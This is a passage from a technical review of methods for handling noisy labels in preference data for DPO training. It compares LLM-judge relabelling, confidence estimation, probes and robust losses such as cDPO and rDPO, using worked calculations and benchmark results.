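The search study also supports checking each pair in both orders. Verdicts that picked the same item in both orders were right 85–93% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. For Gemma-3-4B on the first dataset, keeping only those verdicts would leave 56% of pairs, with 89.5% accuracy.

### Calibrating a panel of judges

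A developer with several judges can use verified pairs to work out how much to trust each one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) weights each judge's vote by its record on such pairs, then adjusts the combined probability to match the observed accuracy. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the formula reverses the less accurate judge's vote. After calibration on half of each benchmark, full panels of 38 to 174 judges predicted the labels better than the five most accurate judges did.

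The reported losses are surprisingly low, however. On JudgeBench, a benchmark designed to be hard for judges, the full panel's loss of 0.016 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. It would be worth testing these gains independently before relying on their size.

### SCOPE: abstaining to limit errors

*SCOPE* uses verified pairs to decide which verdicts to accept. It averages the judge's probability for one of the responses over both orders, then computes the entropy of this average p:

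−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when the averaged probability is 50% and falls towards zero as that probability approaches 0% or 100%. Ranking pairs by entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how far the averaged probability is from 50%, so the improvement over a single run comes from using both orders of the responses.

The method sets the threshold to accept the largest set of low-entropy verdicts in a verified sample that stays within an error limit. For a 10% limit, the number of wrong verdicts plus one must be no more than 10% of the verdicts accepted. Ten accepted verdicts must therefore all be right, and 100 may include at most nine errors.

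Badshah and colleagues used 1,000 human-labelled pairs per benchmark for this step and another 1,000 for testing. The table shows how many verdicts the method kept with a 10% error limit.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, error if all kept | Qwen2.5-7B, share kept | Qwen2.5-14B, error if all kept | Qwen2.5-14B, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% | 15.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 43.0% | 22.1% | 46.6% |
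| MT-bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.8% | 50.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 32.8% | 13.9% | 32.6% | 20.0% |
| JudgeBench | 40.4% | 2.3% | 40.0% | 11.4% |

On the first three benchmarks, the average error among the accepted verdicts was 9.7–9.9%, just under the method's limit. On JudgeBench, the method rightly rejected nearly all verdicts.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper claims. Badshah and colleagues say that it holds for any judge, however poor, as long as the verified pairs and the new pairs come from the same source. But their proof treats the two groups as interchangeable even after the method has chosen a threshold to suit the verified pairs. If a judge is wrong on 25% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, its ten most confident verdicts on the verified sample will all be right about 6% of the time by luck. When that happens, the method accepts some new verdicts, and 25%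 of those are wrong. The error limit therefore depends on the confidence measure ranking verdicts reasonably well, as it did in the main experiments.

A 10% error rate also covers all accepted verdicts, including those that agree with the recorded label. Labels are swapped only where the judge disagrees with them, and the judge is wrong more often in those cases. If 20% of labels are flipped and the judge errs independently on 10% of pairs, the judge disagrees with the recorded label on 26% of pairs. It is right in 69% of those disagreements (18 of every 26). Swapping still helps, but almost a third of the swaps introduce an error.

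### Training a confidence estimator

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, train a small neural network to predict when a judge will agree with people. They simulate five annotators, each with five example verdicts, and run the judge with every subset of each annotator's examples, which by their formula takes 155 runs per pair. The network turns the resulting probabilities into one confidence value. The training loss penalises the network whenever a verdict that people agreed with doesn't score higher, by some margin, than one they disagreed with.

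The method uses about 3,000 training examples per dataset, each with a human verdict to compare against the judge's. The first three columns of results below are ranking scores with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

| Dataset | Token probability | Simulated annotators | Trained estimator | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.599 | 0.610 | 0.706 | 94.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.554 | 0.647 | 0.713 | 51.6% |
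| Chatbot Arena | 0.754 | 0.751 | 0.784 | 92.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.702 | 79.2% |

The last column comes from a separate test with three judges of increasing size, in which a pair moved to the next judge if the previous one wasn't confident enough. The confidence thresholds were set using another 500 labelled pairs, to aim for at least 85% agreement with people. The procedure, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2025, should meet this target in at least 90% of runs. With the trained estimator, it reached that rate on only two of the four datasets, while keeping 37–56% of pairs.

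The procedure starts with the most confident verdicts and lowers the threshold until the estimated risk becomes too high. This assumes that higher confidence reliably means fewer disagreements, and the procedure fails when it doesn't. Training made the assumption more accurate, but it still didn't hold everywhere. On HH-RLHF, the token-probability version never met the target.

### Reading the judge's internal states

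A judge may have useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict human preferences from the judges' internal activations, leaving the judges unchanged. On LLMBar, where the better response is designed to look worse, 50 judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, averaged over both orders of the responses. The best probes reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the influence of length and eight other surface features was removed.

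When every method had the same 256 human labels, a simple probe averaged 68.2% accuracy across four benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for averaging the judge's verdicts over both response orders. Almost all of that gain came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length alone predicts the labels well. On HH-RLHF, where length barely predicts the labels, the same kind of probe scored 56.3% and the averaged verdicts scored 58.2%. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe only when a classifier based on length alone reaches about 75% accuracy.

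They also used the probes to label data for DPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on LLMBar matched human preferences on 46.3% of 80 test pairs. Training on probe labels raised this to 78.7%, close to the 82.5% reached with human labels. On RewardBench 2, probe labels improved accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

The LLMBar result is weaker evidence than it looks, because always choosing the shorter response scores 79.9% on that benchmark. The model may have learned little more from the probe labels than to prefer short answers, which would help on the test pairs but not on ordinary preference data.

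### AURA: choosing which verdicts to check

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, spend human labels where the judge's reliability is least clear. Their method estimates whether people would agree with each verdict and reverses the ones that are probably wrong:

1. Pass both responses through a frozen reward model and subtract its representation of the losing response from that of the winner.
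2. Train a small network on these differences to predict agreement with people, using the verified pairs.
3. Adjust the estimates for uncertain pairs using similar pairs whose status is clearer.
4. Ask people to check selected uncertain pairs, then repeat.

On 2,949 coding comparisons, about 101 human checks raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4's verdicts from 63.9% to 67.2%. On 8,884 comparisons judged by Qwen2.5-7B, about 279 checks raised accuracy from 53.7% to 77.7%. Four standard classifiers had more labels, 590 for the first task and 1,777 for the second, but reached at most 63.2% and 59.2% accuracy.

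The GPT-5.4 gain is only 3.3 points, and the checked pairs make up 3.4% of that dataset. If the final accuracy includes those pairs, the human corrections could directly account for much of the gain. They can't explain the 24-point gain for Qwen, but that result varied by almost 10 points between runs. The main comparison also leaves out the reward model's own preferences, which might be a better starting point than a judge that is right barely more than half the time.

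In an ablation with Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 66.9% with targeted checks and to 66.4% with random ones, which suggests that most of the gain doesn't come from choosing which pairs to check. Without the third step, accuracy fell to 53.4%, so a small change to the method can make it add many more errors than it corrects.

### Checking a judge before relabelling

A developer should run the judge on each pair of responses in both orders and treat the pair as low-confidence if the two verdicts contradict each other, whatever the individual probabilities are. This doubles the number of judge calls, but it removes position bias without labels. It doesn't remove biases that stay the same in both orders, such as a preference for longer responses.

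Because of those biases, the developer needs to check the judge against a verified sample whose labels are more accurate than the dataset's. Suppose the judge's verdicts at some confidence level are right 90% of the time and 20% of the dataset's labels are flipped. Measured against the dataset's own labels, the judge will appear to be right only 74% of the time. That is below the 80% needed for a swap, so the developer would wrongly leave the labels alone. Even a perfect judge would appear to be right only 80% of the time.

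The most direct test is to draw a random sample of the pairs that the judge would swap and have people compare the responses without seeing the original label or the judge's choice. Swapping reduces the number of errors if the judge is right on more than half of those pairs. If the checkers agree with the judge on 65 of 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about nine points, so the result supports swapping. Checkers make mistakes too, but random mistakes only pull the result towards 50%. If checkers err on 20% of pairs, 65% agreement would mean that the judge is right on about 75%.

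The check has to be repeated for each judge and dataset. Qwen2.5-72B's token probabilities ranked its verdicts well on Chatbot Arena (0.754) but were close to chance on HH-RLHF (0.554), so a sample from one dataset would have misled readers about the other.

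## What each approach assumes and when it fails

Correcting the loss changes what a model learns from its existing labels, while a judge adds new evidence. To calculate how much that evidence helps, suppose there are 1,000 preference pairs, each with one right answer, and 20% of the labels are flipped, with the flips spread uniformly.

### The same 1,000 pairs

A flip rate of η multiplies the signal in the labels by 1 − 2η, which is 0.6 here. A label's value depends on the square of this factor, as does the number of samples rDPO needs. Each noisy label is therefore worth about 0.6² = 0.36 clean ones, so the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 360 clean pairs.

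Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, use the same measure for crowd workers, averaging (2p − 1)² across them, where p is a worker's chance of being right. They prove that the number of labels a task needs is inversely proportional to this average. At a flip rate of 50%, a label carries no information, and rDPO's denominator becomes zero, as the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

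The measure is approximate, and most accurate when preferences are close to even. For the running example's 90% preference, a label with a 20% chance of being flipped is worth only 0.17 of a clean one, so the totals below understate the harm from flips.

Correcting the loss doesn't change the 360 units, because cDPO, rDPO and the noisy likelihood all fit their margins to the same labels. In Luo and colleagues' simulated linear model with random flips, for example, rDPO reduced the overall error from 0.632 to 0.406 by restoring the strength of the preferences. But the direction it learned, meaning the relative importance of different features, was still about 22° from the truth, the same as plain DPO's. With clean labels, the error in direction was 9°.

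Knowing where the flips are increases how much can be learned from the labels. In one example from Karger and colleagues, some workers are always right and the rest answer at random. If 60% are always right, 20% of labels are flipped, but telling the two groups apart would yield 600 clean labels out of 1,000. RE-PO tries to get this gain by estimating each labeller's reliability. Karger and colleagues can compare several workers on the same task, but most preference pairs have only one label, so RE-PO compares each labeller's choices with the model's.

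Now add a judge that is right on 85% of pairs, with errors independent of the flips:

| | Label right | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 680 | 170 |
| Judge wrong | 120 | 30 |

- **Swap every disagreement.** All 1,000 labels now match the judge's verdicts, so 15% are wrong. That gives 1,000 × 0.7² = 490 units.
- **Remove every disagreement.** This leaves 710 pairs, of which 30 have wrong labels. The noise is 4.2%, which gives 710 × 0.9155² ≈ 595 units.
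- **Weight each pair ideally.** The 290 disputed pairs still contain a little information. The judge is right on 170 of them, so following it leaves 41% noise and adds 290 × 0.172² ≈ 9 units, for a total of 604. The ideal weight is proportional to 1 − 2 × the error rate, or 0.92 for the agreed pairs and 0.17 for the disputed ones.

If the judge is right 70% of the time, swapping the labels it disputes leaves 30% noise. Removing the disputed pairs leaves 620 pairs with 9.7% noise. In the 380 disputed pairs, the original label is right 240 times and the judge 140 times, so ideal weighting keeps the original label at a weight of 0.26.

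| Treatment | Judge right 85% of the time | Judge right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the labels, with any loss correction | 360 | 360 |
| Swap every disagreement | 490 | 160 |
| Remove every disagreement | 595 | 403 |
| Ideal weighting | 604 | 430 |

A judge that is less accurate than the labels still helps if it is used only to weight them, but it does harm if it overrules them. At a 20% flip rate, swapping every label the judge disagrees with beats leaving the labels alone only if the judge is right more than 80% of the time. Removing those pairs instead beats leaving them alone once the judge is right about 66% of the time. Swapping beats removing only above about 91%, because below that the swapped pairs are too noisy to be given the same weight as the pairs where the judge and label agree.

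Weighting also tolerates errors in the estimate of a judge's accuracy. If a developer believes that the 70% judge is right 85% of the time and weights the pairs accordingly, the result is still about 366 units, whereas swapping based on the same mistaken belief leaves 160.

So far, the calculation has left out differences in the judge's confidence. Suppose the 85% judge is right on 99% of one half of the pairs and 71% of the other half, and its confidence shows which half is which. Swapping only the confident disagreements leaves 1% noise in one half and 20% in the other. Overall noise is then 10.5%, which gives 624 units, more than removing every disagreement does. Ideal weighting gives 699. These gains are the reason for the one-pair swap rule, and they depend on the judge's confidence being well calibrated.

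The same judge may be more useful for labelling new pairs than for checking the old ones. If it labelled 1,000 new pairs instead, it would add 490 units, for a total of 850. That favours methods such as CW-PO when prompts and responses are easy to produce, as long as the judge's errors are random.

### When the judge shares the annotators' bias

Now suppose the annotators and the judge get the same 100 pairs wrong, perhaps because the worse response is longer. 20% of the labels are still wrong and the judge is still right 85% of the time, but the two now agree on 850 pairs, of which 100 (11.8%) are mislabelled. A developer who assumes independent errors would expect 4.2%. Removing the pairs on which the annotators and the judge disagree now gives 497 units instead of 595, and ideal weighting gives 514 instead of 604.

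Even these totals are optimistic, because the units are calculated as if errors were random, and a model can learn systematic errors. The problem is also hard to detect from the data, because the judge's agreement with the recorded labels has risen from 71% to 85% while the judge has become less useful.

Asking more reviewers to approve a preference label may not help if they share the annotator's bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a preference pair in which an annotator picks the longer response and two reviewers then approve the label. A system that treats the approvals as independent becomes more confident with each one, although all three people or models may just favour length. Yang and colleagues prove that such a system can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Repeating a check can't distinguish a right label from a wrong one that the bias favours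 if the check is equally likely to pass both. Asking for a fresh label, instead of approval of the current one, can sometimes distinguish them. Their own system tracks label correctness and bias jointly, but this reduced the expected cost of errors and checks by an average of only 4.65% compared with tracking them separately.

The evidence for shared errors between AI judges is strong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made by giving two kinds of prompt to each of five open models. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.21. For n judges, the equivalent number of independent ones is

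n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on about 92% of the 400 RewardBench pairs they all judged, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer, and also when they are individually accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same one. Pairs of a leading model and a small open one had a lower average correlation, 0.07. Using a different type of system may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes its two kinds of judge as "wrong in the same places".

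This applies most directly to datasets such as UltraFeedback, where a language model supplied the original labels. The evidence is more mixed for human labels. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a finding that fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as AI judges. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared two people with five AI judges on 30 pairs that tested a preference for markdown formatting. The people chose the markdown version 57% of the time, and four of the judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers can find some judge biases by looking for disagreements with people.

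A judge that agrees less with a dataset may therefore be better for cleaning it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in one of the four judges it examined, and warns that accuracy against human preferences can hide such differences. If annotators favoured long responses, that judge would be a good choice even if it agreed with them less. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. This works only if the people who label that set avoid the original annotators' bias.

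### When errors follow a pattern

Bias in the annotators can cause problems too, as well as bias in the judge. Suppose that the longer response is better in 500 of the 1,000 pairs, and that all 200 flips fall on the other 500 because the annotators prefer longer responses. The recorded labels then favour the longer response in 700 pairs. The table shows how strongly each treatment trains the model to prefer longer responses, assuming that the judge has no length bias and is right 85% of the time.

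| Treatment | Share of the training signal favouring the longer response |
|---|---|
| Clean labels | 50% |
| Recorded labels | 70% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 62% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 83% |
| Remove every disagreement | 64% |
| Swap every disagreement | 50% |

rDPO uses the correct overall flip rate here and still makes the bias worse. It treats the recorded 70% as a stronger preference that random flips have weakened, so it "restores" it to 83%. cDPO moves in the right direction, but only because it shrinks every preference, including the real ones.

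Removing also does surprisingly little, although it was much better than swapping when the flips were random. It discards most of the flipped labels but doesn't give the shorter responses the wins they should have had. Swapping restores those wins because this judge's errors are unrelated to length. Swapping with even the 70% judge would bring the share back to 50%, but with much more random noise.

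In simulations by Luo and colleagues, DPO and rDPO both learned a direction about 34° from the true one when the label flips depended on an irrelevant feature. This is consistent with the pessimistic result for rDPO.

Methods that search the labelled data for individual errors work only if those errors stand out. SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues' reward-modelling method, compares recorded labels with the model's predictions for similar responses and ignores the share of labels that fits worst. It can find flips that vary from pair to pair, but it works best when the ignored share is close to the noise rate, which the developer must estimate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may perform poorly if the noise resembles the systematic patterns of clean labels. Labellers who consistently favour longer responses produce this kind of noise.

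### When people really disagree

Now suppose 1,000 comparable pairs have no flipped labels. In 700 the labeller prefers a brief answer, and in 300 a detailed one. A judge that always picks the brief answer will disagree with the 300 minority labels. Swapping or removing those labels trains the model as if everyone preferred brief answers. cDPO with ε = 0.2 fits a 62% preference for brief answers, which overstates the minority preference but keeps the model uncertain. A soft label of 0.7 fits the correct 70%, as does plain DPO if the model averages over the pairs.

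Robust training doesn't always preserve minority views better, however, because it can treat them as labelling mistakes. rDPO with ε = 0.2 would raise the majority's share to 83%, and a symmetric loss would raise it to 100%.

Many methods openly assume that each pair has one noise-free preference. Cao and colleagues do so, which means RE-PO may rate a labeller with unusual tastes as unreliable. Karger and colleagues suggest defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd agrees on, which makes every minority answer an error. That definition is reasonable for some pairs. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts pairs where one response breaks an explicit instruction, so the preference is clear, with pairs that trade practical help against empathy, where both responses can be reasonable.

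Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure how often several answers are acceptable. They recruited 20 people in Malaysia to rate three responses to each of 107 prompts about local issues, with three raters per response. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three raters. Picking a single winner would discard the other acceptable responses. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

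The 79% is weaker evidence of shared viewpoints than it seems. The raters accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. People can also accept two responses and still prefer one. The study does show that a forced choice would hide how often these raters accepted more than one response.

The most direct remedy is to collect several labels per pair and use the split between labellers to set the soft label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that dataset builders should publish each annotator's judgements. It cites HelpSteer2, which first contained only the mean scores from five annotators and later added the individual scores. Smoothing with a single ε is a poor substitute because it adds the same uncertainty to a matter of taste as to a rule that almost everyone accepts.

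### When both responses are bad

Preference losses compare two responses and cannot register that both are poor. If both contain harmful advice, training favours one of them whether the label is kept or swapped. cDPO and rDPO change only how far the model moves between them. Of the treatments discussed here, only removing the pair or giving it almost no weight helps. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) makes the same observation about such pairs, and adds that swapping also damages labels that were correct.

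When both responses in a pair are harmful, a judge can still be highly confident about which is less harmful, so its confidence doesn't identify the pair as a problem. A robust loss won't detect the problem either if the label is correct and matches the model's prediction. Developers have to check separately whether either response is good enough to learn from.

### Practical differences

| | One correction for the whole dataset | Weights from the model being trained | Relabelling with a judge |
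|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | cDPO, rDPO | RE-PO, FA-DPO, RW-DPO | Swapping, removing, soft labels |
| Outside information | None for cDPO; an estimate of the flip rate for rDPO | Usually none; RE-PO also uses labellers' identities | The judge's verdict on every pair |
| Settings to tune | ε, along with β | Often several; RW-DPO has a margin cutoff for reducing a pair's weight, and a second threshold on the weight itself at which it swaps the pair | Choice of judge, prompt, confidence cutoff and treatment |
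| Computing cost | About the same as DPO | Almost no extra for RW-DPO; about double for GAPO | Usually two judge runs per pair; PerpCorrect also retrains its judge repeatedly |
| Human-verified labels | Optional, but useful for choosing ε | Optional, but useful for tuning | Needed to check the judge; about 50 for PerpCorrect and 1,000 per benchmark for SCOPE |
| Can people inspect the corrections? | No, because there are no decisions about individual pairs | Yes, but the weights change during training | Yes, before training starts |
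| Guarantee | For rDPO, a limit on the error if the noise is uniform and the rate is known | Varies; FA-DPO needs accurate predicted flip rates, and PLC-DPO has no guarantee | Usually none for the trained model |

A developer can run a judge once and reuse the cleaned dataset for many models, whereas weights from the model being trained have to be estimated again in every run. For a single small model, the judge may easily use more compute than the training.

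Relabelling's most underrated advantage is probably that people can inspect the changes before a model trains on them. If a judge proposes 290 changes, for example, reviewers can read a sample and reject the whole plan. Robust training produces no list of changes, so reviewers can't catch a bad value of ε this way.

### Where the division blurs

Several of these methods differ mainly in where they get a label's reliability. The noisy likelihood uses the same value for every label, while RE-PO and RW-DPO use the model being trained to help estimate reliability. A judge could supply it instead.

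A single method can behave differently early and late in training. Cao and colleagues point out that the model's predictions are near 50% at first, so RE-PO's confidence in a label is close to the labeller's estimated reliability and the loss behaves like label smoothing. Later, the confidence depends much more on the individual pair.

A separate judge may not have independent evidence about the labels. Wang and colleagues' reward-model ensemble learned from the labels it checks, and PerpCorrect's judge starts with only about 50 outside labels. CleanRM likewise combines a few clean labels with many noisy ones, but uses them to train a reward model.

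Developers can also combine the two approaches if they update the assumed flip rate, ε. In the 1,000-pair example, removing the disagreements reduces the noise from 20% to 4.2%, so a true preference of 90% would appear in the record as about 87%. rDPO with ε = 0.042 would recover the 90%. If the developer left ε at 0.2, rDPO's target would be 111%, which is impossible.

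## Experiments that compare robust losses with cleaned data

Most experiments on noisy preferences compare one robust loss with another, or one cleaning rule with another. Kong and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare the two approaches directly. Their cleaning method, PerpCorrect, beat the robust loss rDPO clearly on OASST1 and narrowly on most of Golden HH, but all the errors they added were random flips. The largest comparison that uses a dataset's own errors is a 2025 benchmark of cleaning methods, which also tested rDPO. Both papers build on a 2024 study of how noise affects plain DPO.

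### How noise affects DPO

Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on each of two datasets, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, and treated its rankings as the truth. A much smaller model, T5-Large, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. A simulated labeller then picked the winners. They tried three labellers:

- one that picks the wrong response with a fixed probability
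- one that errs more often when the two gold scores are close
- one that adds normally distributed noise to each gold score and picks the higher result, as an imperfect reward model would

Each labeller was adjusted until it contradicted the gold ranking on a set share of pairs, from 5% to 50%. After DPO, the gold reward model compared the tuned model's responses with the same model's responses before tuning.

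Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This makes sense because raising noise from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the labels' margin in favor of the better response, which falls from 80 points to 60, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of the remaining 20 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%.

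How accuracy falls as more labels are flipped depends on the data. Im and Li trained models with DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, on two behaviours from Anthropic's model-written evaluations. Accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate when the model's internal representations of the two responses were far apart, but soon began to fall almost linearly when they were close together.

At the same noise rate, the three labellers did about equal harm. That finding probably doesn't extend to other kinds of noise, since none of the three has a systematic bias. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a systematic shift in HelpSteer2's graded labels barely changed the benchmark scores of a reward model trained on them. Replacing half the labels with arbitrary ones lowered the model's RewardBench score from 0.843 to 0.757. A shift may do little damage if it mostly changes how strongly the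 winning response is preferred, rather than which response wins.

Gao and colleagues then tried two common regularisers, a higher β and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Neither reduced the harm from noise, and both sometimes made results worse. They used the ordinary DPO loss, so these results aren't evidence against cDPO or rDPO.

Selecting data by confidence worked better. The confidence in a pair was σ of the gap between its gold scores, and the filter dropped every pair below a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.8 removed over half the data and still improved results at every noise rate, on both tasks, for the two labellers whose errors cluster on close pairs. A cutoff of 0.99 left too little data. The filter did not help with random flips, because they were just as common among the pairs it kept.

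This test favours filtering, since the same gold model supplied the confidence, defined the truth and scored the results. It is also narrow. The filter used only how far apart the gold model rated the responses, and did not check whether the gold model's preference matched the label. That check would have found every random flip, because the gold model's preferences define the correct labels.

### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

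In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li built a benchmark, PrefCleanBench, to compare 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama3-8B on the chosen responses, then applied DPO, with one pass over the data at each stage. They scored the final responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

The methods look for bad pairs in several ways:

- **GPT-4o.** The judge gives both responses a score from 1 to 10. A pair is suspect if the rejected response scores higher.
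- **Reward gap.** Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself, average their gaps between chosen and rejected responses. The pairs with the lowest gaps are suspect.
- **Votes.** Six public reward models vote on each label. One rule requires all six to reject it and another requires a majority.
- **Perplexity.** These rules compare how much the prompt helps a model predict each response, or apply the same measure to the chosen response alone.
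- **Tags.** These rules keep about 6,000 prompts for their complexity or variety, without looking at the labels.

The table gives the average reward, which is comparable only within a column.

| Rule | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep all | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o | Swap | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
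| Reward gap | Remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap | Swap | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| All six vote | Remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| All six vote | Swap | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority vote | Remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote | Swap | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Perplexity gap | Remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
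| Perplexity gap | Swap | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |
| Perplexity, chosen response | Remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Complex prompts | Keep about 6,000 | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Varied prompts | Keep about 6,000 | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |

Swapping the preference labels that GPT-4o marked as wrong gave a lower reward than leaving the data unchanged on all four datasets, while removing those pairs gave a higher reward on three. The only treatment that raised the reward on all four was removing the pairs whose labels a majority of reward models marked as wrong. Five rules for selecting pairs were tested with both swapping and removal on each dataset. Removal gave a higher reward than swapping in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and swapping improved on the uncleaned data in only three of the 20.

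Two of those three gains were on HH-RLHF, where swapping labels on a majority vote raised the reward to 7.010. HH-RLHF also has the strongest evidence of reversed labels. The third gain, on UltraFeedback, was just 0.005.

The GPT-4o result is evidence against only the rule of swapping labels however small the gap between the judge's scores. Scores of 7 and 8 trigger the same swap as scores of 2 and 9. This amounts to swapping whenever the judge is more than 50% sure, but at a 20% flip rate a swap needs 80% confidence. The unanimous vote is closer to a strict confidence cutoff, but swapping on it still failed on three datasets, so a stricter cutoff alone may not be enough.

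### Why removing beat swapping

Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had rejected and 50 that it had kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to these prompts were generic or invented, so reversing the preference couldn't help. Some of the rejected labels were correct.

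They also read HH-RLHF pairs on which GPT-4o and the majority vote disagreed. The two responses were usually of similar quality, and in some pairs both were harmful. They argue that GPT-4o has to choose one response and so keeps about half of these pairs, while the six models split their votes and are more likely to remove them. But if every model guessed at random, the six models would remove fewer pairs than GPT-4o. The majority rule needs four votes out of six to reject a label, which would happen on 34% of pairs, while a single guessing judge would reject 50%, minus any ties. The six models may instead make fewer mistakes when the responses do differ in quality.

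Training length is another possible reason. At the benchmark's batch size, one pass over all 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs takes about 2,500 DPO steps, while one pass over 6,000 takes about 94. The two rules based on prompt tags ignore the labels, yet they beat the uncleaned data on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Better prompts or shorter training could explain this. Removing pairs shortens training but swapping them doesn't, so the comparison between removing and swapping has the same problem. None of the 13 methods removes the same number of pairs at random, which would have been a useful control.

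Swapping the preference labels also changed the data for the first training stage, in which the model imitates the chosen responses. After a wrong swap, the model therefore learned to write the worse response before DPO began.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results are hard to trust. Removing the pairs flagged by majority vote raised the reward to 8.478, but removing only the subset flagged by unanimous vote roughly halved it, to 3.273. Swapping the labels under either vote also gave about 3.2. Since unanimous removal gave a similar reward without any swapping, swapping alone can't explain the drop to 3.179 under majority swapping. Most prompts in this dataset are harmful requests, and some of these models may have switched from refusing to complying. The benchmark has no repeat runs that could settle this.

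Yeh and Li report no error bars, so the best guide to random variation is their test of removing different shares of pairs with the reward-gap rule. On HH-RLHF, removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% gave rewards of 6.143, 5.931, 6.333 and 6.057. These rewards vary by up to 0.4 with no clear trend, so the 0.1-point gains from GPT-4o removal on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are unconvincing. The gains from majority removal on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are much larger and appeared with all five base models tested. Majority removal improved only three of the five models on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2.

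### Robust losses on cleaned data

The benchmark's most relevant test repeats the training with other losses. "Cleaned" here means removing the pairs that the majority vote rejected.

| Loss | Data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Uncleaned | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| DPO | Cleaned | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| IPO | Uncleaned | 5.570 | 3.424 | 4.805 | 6.581 |
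| IPO | Cleaned | 6.495 | 3.715 | 7.209 | 6.760 |
| rDPO | Uncleaned | 4.240 | 3.656 | 4.900 | 5.811 |
| rDPO | Cleaned | 5.390 | 3.789 | 6.036 | 6.155 |

Cleaning raised rDPO's reward on every dataset, so a robust loss and data cleaning can work together. The same cleaning raised the reward in 30 of 32 cases across all eight training algorithms that Yeh and Li tried. The exceptions were CPO on HelpSteer2, where the reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305, and KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF.

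rDPO did worse than plain DPO on all four uncleaned datasets, but this doesn't show that correcting the loss does harm. All the algorithms shared one set of hyperparameters, including β = 0.1 and the learning rate, and the published list gives no ε for rDPO. Those settings probably suit DPO best, because DPO beat all seven alternatives on three of the four datasets. rDPO has a particular reason to need its own settings, since it gives every pair a larger gradient weight than DPO does, and that weight never falls to zero.

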